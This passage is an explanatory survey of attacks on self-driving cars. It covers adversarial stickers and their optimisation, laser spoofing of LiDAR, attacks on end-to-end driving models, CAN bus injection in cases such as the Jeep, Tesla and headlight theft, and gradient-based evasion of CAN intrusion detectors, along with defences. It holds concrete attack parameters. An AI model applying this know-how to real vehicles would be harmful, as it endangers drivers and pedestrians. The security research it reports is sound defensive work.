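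Software settings are harder to discover and can matter a great deal. Positioning software typically matches points in a new scan with earlier points only if they are less than a set distance apart. In simulations for *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a false wall caused the largest position error when it moved at 9.8 metres per second if this limit was 1 metre, and at 4.9 metres per second if it was 0.5 metres. At ten scans a second, a common rate, the wall would move 0.98 or 0.49 metres between scans, just within the limit. If it moved faster and exceeded the limit, the software would stop matching its points.

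### Making a sticker work from every distance

A digital perturbation has to work on one image. A sticker has to work on many, because the camera records the sign from a different distance and angle in each frame, and the light may change too. Attackers usually deal with this through a method called expectation over transformations. They optimise the sticker's average effect over many simulated views:

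minimise over δ:  E_{t∼T} [ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y* ) ].

- **δ** is the printed pattern. It has to fit the area of the sticker and use colours that a printer can produce.
- **x** is a picture of the unaltered object.
- **t** is one transformation. It places the pattern on the object and then changes the view, for example by shrinking, tilting, darkening or blurring it.
- **T** is the range of transformations the attacker expects, including how often each occurs.
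- **f** is the model, usually a surrogate, and **y*** is the output the attacker wants.
- **L** is the loss, measured against y*.
- **E** is the average over transformations drawn at random from T.

An attacker cannot average over every possible view, so at each step the attacker samples a few dozen, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to update the pattern.

A pattern that has to work in several views must be stronger than one that has to work in only one. Suppose a linear model's score depends on two spots on a sign, with weights of 2 and −3 when seen from nearby and 2 and 3 when seen from far away. An attacker who needs only the nearby view can change both spots by ε and lower the score by 5ε. For both views, only the first spot is useful, because any change to the second helps in one view and does equal harm in the other. The score then falls by only 2ε, so the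 attacker needs a change 2.5 times as large for the same drop.

Distance also rules out fine detail. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres but only 15 at 50 metres. At 50 metres, each pixel averages a 5-centimetre patch of the sign, which erases any finer pattern. A sticker that works at both distances therefore needs bold shapes and strong colours, which people can easily see. They may still ignore it, since many signs have graffiti or old stickers on them.

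The method also depends on how well T matches reality. An attacker who leaves out rain or headlights may find that the sticker fails at night. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, use a worst case as well as sampled views:

minimise over δ the maximum over b and s of L( f(x, δ, b, s), y* ),

where b is a small change to the background and s is a small change to the model's other inputs, such as navigation data. The optimisation alternates between making the surroundings as unfavourable as possible and improving the pattern for those surroundings. An average can hide a complete failure in a few views, whereas this version concentrates on the views that cause the most trouble.

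### Traffic signs on commercial cars

Researchers have been fooling sign-recognition models with printed patterns since at least 2017. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six such studies, which used stickers to keep a model from detecting a sign or posters to make it detect one that wasn't there. Only two of the six tested commercial vehicles, and each tested a single vehicle model. Another study not on the list, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system on the road.

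Wang and colleagues tested whether such results hold for cars in general, using four recent cars from popular brands that they borrowed or rented. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, and computed each on two surrogate models. They stuck the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove towards them at 5 mph in sunny weather. They tested each combination of car, sign, attack and surrogate three times.

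| Car and sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Did the car store a detected sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three about 13% of the time. But an attacker who picked one of these attacks for an unknown car would probably have failed.

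Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason is that some cars keep responding to a sign after it is out of view. They showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once.

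A simplified version of their calculation shows how large the difference is. If a car can detect a sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to register the sign, it has m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each chance, then

success in hiding a sign = xᵐ, and success in showing a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

If an attack has five chances and each succeeds with probability x = 0.5, an attack that hides a sign works 3% of the time and one that shows a false sign works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements on research models. The white-box form of RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, averaged a 56.8% success rate across all distances, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%.

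This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Car 1 did not store signs and still resisted every attack, while the only car the attacks fooled did store them. The formula also assumes the chances are independent. If an attack that works at 20 metres usually also works at 15 metres, the formula underestimates its success.

The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. A car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to register a sign as one at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% probability of preventing detection at each chance, it would hide the sign completely 59% of the time with five chances but only 4% of the time with 30. The attacks might therefore work better on an ordinary road than they did in the car park.

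The calculation suggests that false signs are the greater danger, but Wang and colleagues did not test them on the four cars. Someone who can put up an adversarial poster could also put up an ordinary copy of a speed-limit sign, which every car should recognise without any attack on the model. The adversarial version is useful only if the attacker needs people to mistake it for something harmless.

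### Hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 km/h

Laser attacks can be very effective against a LiDAR on a laboratory bench, but on the road the attacker has to keep hitting a small sensor on a moving car. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, this is harder than attacking a stationary vehicle because the false signal has to match the vehicle's motion. Earlier physical tests on moving targets reached at most 5 km/h, apart from one in which the attacker travelled alongside.

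Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that aims lasers at a vehicle's LiDAR. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by the laser light it emits, and a motor turns two attack lasers towards it. The simplest attack fires pulses at such a high rate that false echoes replace the real ones. The points that represent an object then disappear or scatter, and the detection software no longer recognises the object.

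The researchers placed the device beside a private road, and a pedestrian stood 10 metres in front of it, on the side the car would come from. A human driver drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof toward the device from about 110 metres away, four times at each of six speeds. The table gives the results at 60 km/h for two LiDAR models. The AT128 checks its echoes for a pattern in the pulses, so the researchers used a more advanced attack against it.

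| Distance from car to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Horizon results are strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away, which is roughly the distance it needs to brake from 60 km/h. The AT128 results are convincing only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate at that range is not evidence that the laser had an effect.

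In another series at 60 km/h, the team added false points to the output of an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern, creating a "wall" of about 1,000 points at 20 to 30 metres.

No self-driving software controlled the car in these fast tests. To test the attack on such software, Sato and colleagues used a small experimental vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. Under attack at 5 km/h, it hit the inflatable car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a wall that existed only in its LiDAR data. It is reasonable to infer from the two sets of tests that the attack could cause a crash at high speed, but nobody has demonstrated one. The device also relies on a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height, and commercial robotaxis may have defences that Autoware lacks.

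### Why a wrong detection may not change the driving

In a conventional self-driving system, a wrong detection has to pass through several more stages before it affects the brakes or the steering. The software combines data from different sensors, follows each object from frame to frame, predicts where it will go and plans a path. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers to see how errors pass through these stages.

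Combining sensors can stop an error immediately. If a laser erases a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera may still show them. But of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning in the review, researchers had tested only four on systems that combine sensors. High success rates for the other 55 therefore don't show that those attacks would affect a car with both a camera and a LiDAR.

Tracking software can absorb brief errors because it keeps an object on its list for a while after the object is no longer detected. If the software drops an object only after ten missed frames in a row, an attack that hides the object in 90% of frames has about a 35% chance of hiding it throughout a given run of ten, assuming the frames are independent. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on predicted movements in which manipulating six frames in a row was much harder than manipulating one.

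A false object also has to appear where the car will react to it. A car is unlikely to brake hard for an obstacle far ahead, and placing false LiDAR points less than 5 metres from a modern sensor is difficult. Zhang and colleagues consider a moving false vehicle more practical. It can appear at a moderate distance and move as if about to cut in, so that the software predicts a collision and brakes before the false vehicle gets close.

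These safeguards depend on how the car is built. In the tests by Sato and colleagues, Autoware used LiDAR data to detect obstacles, so the crash into the inflatable car does not show what would have happened if a camera had contributed. Zhang and colleagues leave out end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. Such a network may have no separate tracker to correct a brief error.

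### Attacks on end-to-end driving systems

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. It simulated sound waves that blur camera images and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes to them. A separate test digitally injected false objects. The attacks altered only the camera images.

The study scores each drive from 0 to 100 by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for every offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one other vehicle scores 60.

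| Simulated interference | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Strong stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Strong stripes in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

Constant blur ruined both systems' performance even though their other sensors worked normally. Having several sensors therefore doesn't guarantee safety, because a network may learn to depend heavily on one of them. Interfuser generally did better under attack, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its additional safety controller.

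The figures for occasional interference are much less reliable. Interfuser scored higher with strong stripes in every 11th frame than with no interference at all, which suggests that chance events on the road had a large effect. The comparison uses a single route of 1,130 metres, and the scores appear to come from single runs. The researchers added the blur directly to the images, so the study does not show whether a loudspeaker could produce it in moving traffic.

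Sun and colleagues tried to steer a car to a place of their choice rather than just make it crash. Their attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the target in a car with a screen on the back. The screen shows one of five patterns, each optimised to make the target steer left or right by 6 or 18 degrees or go straight. A rear-facing camera films the target, and if the target drifts from the attacker's route, software picks the pattern that should bring it back.

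In CARLA, the attack led the target to the chosen place on 34 of 39 routes, for each of two driving models. Success fell as the routes got longer:

| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

This attacker had the weights of the driving model or of one that behaved similarly. Sun and colleagues also tested patterns on two models that the patterns had not been optimised for. Over four routes, the target covered between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route. But the original and new models used the same type of image-processing network, so the result is weak evidence of whether the attack would work on a commercial car with an unknown design.

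The physical test was much more limited. In two indoor settings, a toy-sized car followed another that had a phone on its back. Patterns on the phone's screen turned the following car's steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 10 to 13 degrees to the right, but the researchers did not try to divert it to a destination. A driving model may tend to follow the vehicle ahead anyway, so a control run with a blank screen would help show how much the patterns contribute in traffic.

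Weather can also defeat the attack. On one simulated route, it failed in 3 of 14 combinations of weather and light, twice because heavy rain blurred the pattern and once because low sun changed its colours. The attacker must also stay directly ahead of the target through every junction, which a red light or another car can prevent.

### Hardening the sensor

| Measure | What it makes harder | What an attacker can still try |
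|---|---|---|
| Optical filter | Attacks with light the sensor doesn't need | Light of the wavelength it does need, or an altered object |
| Shielding and damping | Electromagnetic interference and sound | A stronger or closer source |
| Random pulse timing | False LiDAR points at a chosen distance | Erasing points with rapid pulses |
| Pulse fingerprints | Erasing points with rapid pulses | Even faster pulses at selected moments |
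| Agreement between sensor types | Attacks on one sensor | Fooling several sensors, or the one that dominates |
| Agreement over time | Sudden or brief errors | Slow, smooth changes |

A filter can protect a camera from invisible infrared light, which the camera doesn't need to read a sign, but blocking visible light would blind it. A LiDAR has to admit its own wavelength, so an attacker can use a laser of the same wavelength. Similarly, a metal housing and careful earthing weaken interference in the circuits, but a satellite receiver's antenna has to stay open to radio waves. Some drone controllers use several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is less likely to disturb them all.

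Randomly timing a LiDAR's pulses works well against false points. If the LiDAR delays each pulse by a random amount of up to one microsecond, an attacker who can't predict the delay can't place a false point more accurately than to within about 150 metres, because light travels 300 metres in that time and the LiDAR halves the distance to account for the round trip. The false points therefore won't form a wall. But an attacker who only wants to erase a pedestrian doesn't need to control distance, and can use the rapid-pulse attack without knowing when the LiDAR fires.

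Pulse fingerprints address this weakness. The LiDAR sends its pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the right gap. Sato and colleagues measured one LiDAR whose gap varied between 250 and 450 nanoseconds. An attacker can defeat the check by firing so fast that some pair of pulses matches by chance. At 24 million pulses a second, the pulses are 42 nanoseconds apart, so some pair always has a gap within 21 nanoseconds of the correct one.

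Such a rate overheats the laser, which is why the simple attack removed at most 20% of the points on two LiDARs with fingerprints. Sato and colleagues' improved attack detects the LiDAR's light and fires only while the LiDAR scans the target, which gives the laser time to cool. It removed 96% of the points on one model and all of them on the other, within an area 20 degrees wide. On the first model, widening the area to 60 degrees reduced the share to 38%. The fingerprint therefore forces the attacker to use better equipment and hide a smaller area. Manufacturers can't make the fingerprint much more complex, because extra pulses use more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or reduce the sensor's range.

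None of these measures affects a sticker, because the light from a sticker is genuine. Software can look for suspicious patterns instead. Sun and colleagues tried smoothing areas with unusually sharp contrasts, and successful diversions on short routes fell from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. But in four of the five failed diversions, the target still covered 98 to 99% of the attacker's route, so a passenger would have ended up very close to where the attacker wanted.

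Comparing different types of sensor is a more general defense, since a sticker that fools a camera has no effect on a satellite receiver or a LiDAR's distance measurements. The protection is incomplete because the sensors measure different things. A LiDAR, for example, can confirm that a sign is there but may not be able to read it. Zhang and colleagues also describe two attacks on systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. One uses an object whose shape and surface fool both sensors together. The other changes only the LiDAR data but places the false points where they outweigh the camera data.

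Checking sensor readings for consistency over time helps against crude interference. Sahu and colleagues trained a detector to compare the images from three cameras with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. However, the test used the same three kinds of attack as the training, and the researchers did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. Attackers can also avoid sudden changes by, for example, forging satellite signals that start at the vehicle's true position and shift it gradually, so that each new reading agrees with the last.

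A car that detects an attack still has to respond to it. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as human drivers should when they can't see well, but they say the right response depends on the situation and remains an open problem. Stopping whenever sensors disagree would prevent many collisions, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser halt traffic by disturbing a single sensor, without fooling the model.

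## How a vehicle's network separates an intruder from the model's inputs

Someone who breaks into a car's internal network might be able to alter the camera images directly instead of changing what the camera sees. But a modern car contains dozens of computers on several networks, and the ones outsiders can reach most easily usually have no connection to the camera images. What an intruder can do to the driving model depends on which computer they control and what it is connected to.

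### The computers and wires in a modern car

Layouts differ between manufacturers, but in a typical car with driver assistance, each camera sends its images over its own high-speed cable to a central driving computer. LiDARs usually use automotive Ethernet, a version of ordinary network cabling for vehicles. The driving computer runs the models, plans a path and sends commands to electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that control functions such as braking or steering.

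Many of these commands travel over a CAN bus, a message line that many ECUs share. A car often has several, perhaps one for the engine and brakes and another for the doors and lights. A gateway connects them and controls which messages can pass between them.

Most connections to the outside world lead to a different part of the car. The infotainment unit, which runs the radio, navigation and central screen, handles Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. This unit or a separate modem connects to the cellular network, through which the manufacturer's servers send software updates and remote commands such as unlocking the doors. Mechanics use a diagnostic port under the dashboard, which leads to the gateway or, in many older cars, straight to a CAN bus.

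Bosch developed CAN in 1986 for networks that had no outside connections. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) explains that every device on the bus can read every message and can send its own whenever the line is idle. Each message has an ID number that indicates its content, such as wheel speed, but nothing that proves who sent it. If two devices start sending at once, the message with the lower ID goes first. An intruder can therefore forge another device's messages, or block all other messages by constantly sending ones with low IDs.

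An intruder who controls a vehicle's CAN bus does not also control the camera images, because the bus is too slow to carry them. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 921,600 bytes. A standard CAN message holds 8 bytes, so the image would need 115,200 messages. Even at the bus's top speed of 1 megabit per second, sending it would take more than seven seconds, and a camera produces about 30 images a second.

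### Four requirements and four footholds

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, reviewed 14 published attacks on the models in autonomous vehicles and identified four requirements that such attacks commonly have:

- **Model parameters.** The attacker needs the weights to compute gradients.
- **Model output.** The attacker needs to see the model's answers to their queries.
- **Direct input.** The attacker needs to change the images between the camera and the model.
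- **Physical implementation.** The attacker needs to place a pattern in the real world, on a road the target will use.

Network security mainly affects attacks that feed input directly to the model. Marchiori and colleagues consider direct input realistic only if the attacker has gained control of the car's internal network. Physical attacks need no such control. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report by two European Union bodies, Dede, Hamon and colleagues likewise note that attacks with road paint or stickers may not require access to a vehicle's internal system.

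However, "control of the internal network" covers very different situations. The next table shows what an intruder could typically do from each of four places in the car.

| Foothold | Can they write to the model's input? | Can they see its output? | Can they command the brakes or steering directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infotainment unit | No | Partly, if the screen shows detected cars and signs | Only if its messages can reach the right CAN bus |
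| CAN bus | Not the images, but perhaps speed, steering angle or radar data | The resulting commands, if they cross that bus | Yes, if the ECUs accept forged messages |
| Camera link | Yes, for that camera | Only by watching what the car does | No |
| Driving computer | Yes, for every sensor | Yes, including scores, and often the weights too | Yes, within limits that the ECUs enforce |

An intruder on a car's camera link can't command the brakes and has to fool the vision model instead. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists evasion and man-in-the-middle attacks (in which an intruder alters data passing between two devices) as separate threats to a car's vision system. An intruder on the camera link could combine them by adding an adversarial perturbation to each image in transit. But tapping the camera cable usually requires physical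 access to the car, and someone with that access could also damage the brakes.

An intruder in the driving computer can send a steering command directly or alter the images so that the model produces the command. Altering the images takes more work, but the records of a resulting crash might then look like those of an ordinary recognition error.

Marchiori and colleagues conclude that keeping model architectures secret is the best protection until effective defences exist, although they acknowledge that this is "security by obscurity". The advice has an important weakness for cars, because an attacker can buy the hardware that contains the model, open it and take as long as they like to extract the software.

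### Comparing the footholds on a small vehicle

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared attacks at several of these points on one small robot with a single camera, which followed a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network predicted a point on the road to aim for, and the software turned that point into a steering command. They assumed that the intruder had already broken in and knew the model completely.

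Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, with ten runs per attack. The table gives the average difference from normal steering, on the robot's steering scale.

| Attack | Where it takes effect | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | – |
| Replacing the model's output | After the model | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| PGD perturbation | Just before the model | 0.42 | 68.5% |
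| Replacing the image with an artificial one | Between camera and model | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Projecting false lane lines | On the road | 0.27 | None |
| One-step perturbation | Just before the model | 0.27 | 21.1% |
| Adding random noise | Between camera and model | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| Dropping images | Between camera and model | 0.08 | 74.8% |
| Delaying images | Between camera and model | 0.07 | 75.4% |

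Replacing the output had the largest average effect and required no knowledge of the model, but the result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the study does not mark it as statistically significant. Replacing the whole image also worked somewhat better than the one-step perturbation, which required the model's weights. This supports the view that an intruder with full write access has little need for subtle changes.

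The results are weaker evidence of how well PGD works. The perturbation limit was ε = 1 on the model's normalised scale, or about 57 of the 255 brightness levels, and a change that large would be plainly visible. PGD started from a random point within that limit and took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each value by only 0.1 from there. Most of the perturbation was therefore probably random noise, and a better-tuned attack might steer the robot further. Computing the perturbation multiplied the processing time per image by about 35, which would make the attack easy to notice.

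The projected lane lines were as effective as the one-step perturbation, and the attacker needed only a projector beside the track to create them. Securing the robot's network would have stopped every attack in the table except the projection.

Nguyen and colleagues measured steering rather than crashes, and a full-sized car with several sensors might respond differently. They propose authenticating steering commands and isolating the channel that carries them, but did not test either measure.

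### The Jeep: from the cellular network to the brakes

Researchers had shown since 2010 that forged CAN messages could affect a car's physical functions. Critics objected that sending such messages required close physical access to the car. Valasek and Miller (2015) answered them in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by remotely controlling some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

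The work took a year, according to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*. The pair first considered the car's Wi-Fi, but guessing the password would have meant driving next to the car for an hour. The cellular connection was a better target because it was usually on by default. From there, the attack had four steps.

1. **Find a car.** The pair could scan the network of Sprint, a mobile operator, for vehicles with Fiat Chrysler's Uconnect infotainment system, as Security Affairs reports. The scan gave them the identity and location of each car.
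2. **Take over the infotainment unit.** The unit had a network service that accepted commands from other devices on Sprint's network without a password.
3. **Reach the CAN buses.** The unit's main processor couldn't send arbitrary CAN messages, but a second chip inside the same unit could. That chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so the researchers installed their own version.
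4. **Command the ECUs.** The unit had connections to both of the car's main CAN buses, so no gateway stood between it and the brakes.

According to Fortune (2015), the researchers' commands passed through the entertainment system to the dashboard, steering, brakes and transmission. The researchers used no adversarial example, since they sent the commands directly to the ECUs.

The ECUs' own checks still limited what the researchers could do. The Jeep accepted steering commands from its parking assistant only at low speed and in reverse, and its safety systems rejected some other dangerous commands above 5 mph. In 2016, Miller and Valasek got around these limits, this time with a laptop plugged into the car. Fiat Chrysler argued that its repairs to the earlier flaws would have stopped anyone from doing this remotely, but Miller and Valasek disputed that.

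Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models with Uconnect might also be vulnerable. Sprint blocked the traffic the attack relied on, which protected cars whose owners had not yet installed the repair.

### Tesla: using one car to prepare an attack on others

In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes both a break-in and attacks on the driving models. The researchers gained full control of the driving computer in a Tesla Model S. They could then steer the car with a wireless gamepad by sending commands from that computer, without using its vision models.

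The team also used its access to study those models. One switches on the windscreen wipers when it recognises rain in the camera image. The researchers fed this model altered images and observed its scores as they searched for a pattern it would mistake for rain. They then showed the pattern on a screen in front of the car, and the wipers started.

In their best-known test, the researchers placed three small stickers on the road, and the car's software detected them as part of a lane marking. With automatic steering on, the car moved towards the lane for oncoming traffic.

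| Test | Did preparing it require control of a driving computer? | Did carrying it out require control of the target's driving computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a gamepad | Yes | Yes |
| Starting the wipers | Yes, to see the scores | No, only a screen in front of the camera |
| Misleading the lane recognition | It helped to test different markings | No, only stickers on the road |

The lane and wiper tests show how breaking into one's own car can help prepare a physical attack on other cars. A car that nobody can break into is therefore still at risk if somebody can break into another car that runs the same model.

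Tesla replied that it had already fixed the main vulnerability in updates in 2017 and 2018. It also considered the road-marking attack unrealistic, because a driver can take over with the steering wheel or brakes at any time. That argument is reasonable for driver assistance if the driver is paying attention, but it does not apply to a car without a driver.

### Stealing a car through its headlight

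*CAN Injection* (2023), by the engineer Ken Tindell, describes how thieves used forged CAN messages to steal a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a security researcher in London. They pulled away part of the bumper and unplugged a headlight. Modern headlights contain an ECU, so the cable behind them includes a CAN connection.

Tindell and Tabor bought a theft device of the same kind, hidden inside a portable speaker case. When a thief connects the device to the headlight cable, it sends a message that normally means the car has recognised a valid key. The gateway forwards the message to the engine's bus, and the engine controller switches off the immobiliser. Another message unlocks the doors. The device also contains a circuit that keeps other ECUs from interrupting its messages.

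This car had a gateway between its CAN buses, but the gateway did not stop the theft. The engine controller has to receive a message that the key is valid, so the gateway had to let such messages through, and it could not check who had sent them. The thieves needed a few minutes beside the car and cheap electronics, but no knowledge of machine learning.

### Vehicle break-ins disclosed in 2025 and 2026

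Researchers continue to find ways into cars, though the results vary a great deal in how close they come to the driving functions.

In January 2025, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed that they had taken over an employee's account on a Subaru web portal. The account let them locate customers' cars, unlock them and start their engines. They never had to enter a car's internal network, because the manufacturer's server sent the commands. The portal gave them no control over a moving car's steering or brakes.

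At the Black Hat Asia conference in April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Its researchers entered the infotainment unit through Bluetooth, then used the car's cellular connection to keep control remotely. They got past the gateway's filtering and could operate the doors, mirrors, wipers and lights and turn the steering wheel.

In July 2025, the same group disclosed PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in Bluetooth software used in Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda cars. An attacker within Bluetooth range could run programs on the infotainment unit. Volkswagen said that intruders could not reach the steering, driver assistance, engine or brakes this way, because those functions run on a different control unit with its own protection. This is Volkswagen's own assessment, and the researchers had not demonstrated an attack that moved from the infotainment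 unit to other systems in these cars.

At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in January 2026, a team from the French company Synacktiv gained full control of a Tesla infotainment system through its USB port. The demonstration covered only that system.

None of these four disclosures involved changing the images that a driving model receives. This fits the layout of the network, because the easiest entry points lead to the infotainment unit or the manufacturer's servers, and from there an intruder reaches locks, engines and perhaps steering before any camera data. The disclosures don't prove that such an attack is impossible, since researchers choose their targets based on what they can test and what a contest rewards.

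### What each protection closes

| Measure | Path it closes | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway with strict rules | Commands that a unit has no reason to send | Forged messages of a permitted type |
| Separate zones | Direct access from an infected unit to the rest of the car | Attacks on the computers that connect the zones |
| Message authentication | Messages from devices without the right key | Messages from a hijacked ECU that has the key |
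| Secure boot | Altered software that survives a restart | Flaws in approved software while it is running |
| Signed updates | Installing software that the manufacturer didn't approve | Stolen signing keys and flaws in the checking program |
| Limits in the ECUs | Dangerous commands in the wrong situation | Harmful commands that look normal |

A gateway works best when it permits only a short list of messages. For example, it might let the infotainment unit request a change in cabin temperature, but never in brake pressure. Such a list would have blocked the path that Valasek and Miller used, if the infotainment unit had no other connection to the brakes. The gateway itself must also resist attack. In 2016, Keen Lab replaced the software on a Tesla's gateway, and Tesla responded by making its ECUs check a digital signature before accepting an update.

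Message authentication would have been more useful against the headlight theft. The sender and the receiver share a secret key, and the sender computes

tag = MAC(key, message ID, data, counter),

where MAC stands for message authentication code. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter goes up with each message, so an attacker can't record a genuine "valid key" message and replay it later.

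A CAN message holds only 64 bits, too few for a full 128-bit tag, so manufacturers shorten the tag. If the tag has 24 bits and the transmitted part of the counter has 8, half of the message remains for data. An attacker who guesses the tag has a chance of 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million. At 100 guesses a second, getting a single forged message accepted would take about two days on average, and a receiver that counts failed tags would detect the attack long before then. CAN FD, a newer version with up to 64 bytes per message, leaves room for longer tags.

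How ECUs share keys matters as much as the length of the tag. If all ECUs on a bus share one key, an intruder who controls any of them can imitate the others. With a separate key for each pair of sender and receiver, a hijacked headlight ECU could send only headlight messages. However, the manufacturer would have to install and manage many more keys, and a garage replacing an ECU would need a way to give the new one its keys.

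These defenses don't protect against a hijacked driving computer, because the brakes have to act on its commands. Message authentication also can't detect a model's mistake. If a sticker makes the model steer towards oncoming traffic, the driving computer attaches a valid tag to the command and the steering ECU accepts it.

Secure boot and signed updates control which software a computer runs. With signed updates, the computer checks the manufacturer's signature before installing anything. This would have stopped Valasek and Miller from replacing the software on the Jeep's second chip. Secure boot makes a similar check every time the computer starts. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software can still take control, but may lose it at the next restart and have to break in again.

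Limits in the ECUs are the last barrier against bad commands, whether they come from an intruder or a fooled model. A steering ECU could, for instance, reject commands for sharp turns at motorway speed. The limits can't be very tight, since a car sometimes has to swerve or brake hard to avoid a collision.

### Evading a detector on the CAN bus

Older CAN buses have no authentication, so carmakers and researchers have added intrusion detection systems, which monitor the traffic and raise an alarm if it looks unusual. Many of these detectors are machine-learning models, so they may give an intruder on the bus a target for an adversarial attack.

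Longari and colleagues tested six such detectors. Like the water-network detector that Erba and colleagues studied, each compares the actual data with the values expected from its training. It raises an alarm if the difference, an anomaly score L(x) for the messages x, exceeds a threshold θ.

The attacker controls one device on the bus and starts with a harmful sequence of messages. They then adjust the values in it until the score falls below the threshold. The most successful method, an adaptation of an algorithm called DeepFool, repeats the step

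x_new = x − (1 + ε) · (L(x) − θ) · ∇L / ‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the score and ε adds a small margin. Suppose the score is 0.5 above the threshold and the gradient for two values is (2, 1). The squared length of the gradient is 5, so without the margin the step lowers the values by 0.2 and 0.1. The score falls by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, exactly to the threshold. If the attacker can change only the first value, the same step lowers the score by 0.4, and they have to continue. In the study, the attacker could change only their own messages and had to round the results to numbers that a CAN message can contain.

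The study compared a white-box attacker with a grey-box attacker, who had the detector's training data but not its design, and a black-box attacker, who had only separate recordings of similar traffic. The grey-box and black-box attackers computed the changes on a surrogate detector. The table shows how much the share of harmful messages detected changed on average, in percentage points.

| Attacker's knowledge | DeepFool | Gradient steps of fixed length |
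|---|---|---|
| White-box | −30.9 | −20.1 |
| Grey-box | −10.4 | −5.7 |
| Black-box | −10.4 | −5.2 |

Stealing the training data made almost no difference, while knowing the exact detector tripled the effect of DeepFool. A leak of the detector is therefore a bigger concern for a manufacturer than a leak of its training recordings. However, the black-box attacker had an advantage that a real one might lack, because in the study's main dataset the recordings for the surrogate and the detector came from the same car, an Alfa Romeo Giulia. A real attacker would probably have to record another car of the same model.

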